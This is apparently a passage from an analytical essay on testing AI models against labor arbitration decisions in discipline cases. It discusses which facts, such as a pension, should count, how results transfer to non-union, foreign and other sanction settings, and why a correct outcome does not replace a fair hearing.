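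Arbitrators can at least say what they think should count. Suppose the machine operator who cleared a jam without using his safety lock is 18 months away from a full pension. Some arbitrators decide the case knowing about the pension, and others decide it without being told. A separate group answers whether the pension should matter and why.

| Should the pension count? | Does it change decisions? | A model that ignores the pension |
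|---|---|---|
| Most arbitrators say yes | Yes | Is missing something |
| Most say no | Yes | Is probably judging better on this point |
| Most say no | No | Agrees with the arbitrators |
| They are divided | Either | Has taken one side of a real dispute |

A fact that arbitrators reject in principle may still be evidence of something relevant. An arbitrator who likes a grievant could be responding to his honesty, which bears on whether he would break the rule again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that a file doesn't record from noise, such as the judge's fatigue. In a bail study they describe, some judges did better than an algorithm, apparently because they found relevant details in the case reports. The extra information didn't help the weaker judges, who were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though that predicted very little.

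### Other employers, countries and sanctions

Arbitration awards come from unionized workplaces, where the employer has agreed to a just cause standard. Most American workers have no union, and private employers can usually dismiss them without cause, as long as the reason isn't illegal. A non-union employer might learn from a high-scoring model what just cause would require, but the answer wouldn't describe the employer's legal obligations.

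A non-union case would also reach the model in a different form. In arbitration, the union presents the grievant's side. Many other employees have nobody to do this, which may hurt their chances. In the Australian cases, compared with workers who represented themselves, workers with a lawyer had 4.6 times the odds of winning when a former manager decided the case, and 12 times the odds when a former union representative did. Representation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because lawyers may have chosen stronger cases. Still, a model that does well with two competent sets of arguments could do worse with an angry email from somebody who has just lost a job. A researcher could test this by rewriting the grievant's arguments as an unrepresented employee might put them.

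Managers face a different question from arbitrators, because they have to choose from the whole range of penalties, including none. Awards rarely show that a penalty was too light, so an employer that wants a model to recommend penalties would first need to test it against penalties that arbitrators set from scratch.

Changes in the law can change outcomes even within one country. Freyens and Gong found that two reforms of Australian dismissal law, in force from 2006 and 2009, had strong effects. The first exempted businesses with fewer than 100 employees and made it harder to challenge a dismissal on procedural grounds. The second reversed much of this. A model tested on decisions from one of these periods could be wrong about the next, so a score on American awards is little guide to how it would handle dismissals in Australia or Britain. Each country would need a new test with local decisions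 and adjudicators.

Schools that suspend students, licensing boards that discipline doctors, and online platforms that ban users also have to fit a penalty to an offense and a record, so some of what a model gets right about proportionality might carry over. But the penalties serve different purposes. A licensing board has to protect patients, and a doctor's 20 years of service doesn't make a dangerous mistake safer for the next patient. A school usually has to consider a child's education as well as the misconduct. Changing one fact at a time would still work as a test for these sanctions, but people who know the field would have to supply the expected answers.

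### A fair result and a fair hearing

A written file leaves out the witnesses' manner and how their stories held up under questioning. It is hard to know how much that matters, because demeanor can mislead an arbitrator as well as help one. A hearing also lets the grievant tell their story, challenge the accuser and answer questions from the person who will decide. Southey and colleagues cite research suggesting that the parties to dismissal cases mostly pursue them for reasons other than money. A model that read the file and reached the same result as an arbitrator would not give the employee that chance to be heard.

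Arbitrators don't treat a correct result as a substitute for fair procedure. Daugherty, for example, reinstated the fiber-drum operator because nobody had investigated. An employer that fired somebody on a model's recommendation, without asking for the employee's side, would be making the same mistake. Even a perfect score on the test's due process questions wouldn't change this, because they test whether the model can identify unfair procedure by an employer, not whether a decision by the model would itself be fair procedure.

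Besides reading a file, a model could question both sides, let each reply to the other and ask for missing documents. To test this, researchers could stage hearings with actors and real advocates, have arbitrators run some and the model run others, and compare which facts each uncovered. They should also ask the actors playing the grievants whether they had a proper chance to answer the charge. Actors have no job to lose, so a good result would justify only a small trial with volunteers.

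Posner and Saran suggest that AI might one day decide low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the decisions. The closest match in workplace discipline is a dispute over points under a no-fault attendance plan in which the penalty is only a warning. The reviewer would need to hear from the employee as well as read the model's explanation, because the employee would otherwise have had no hearing.
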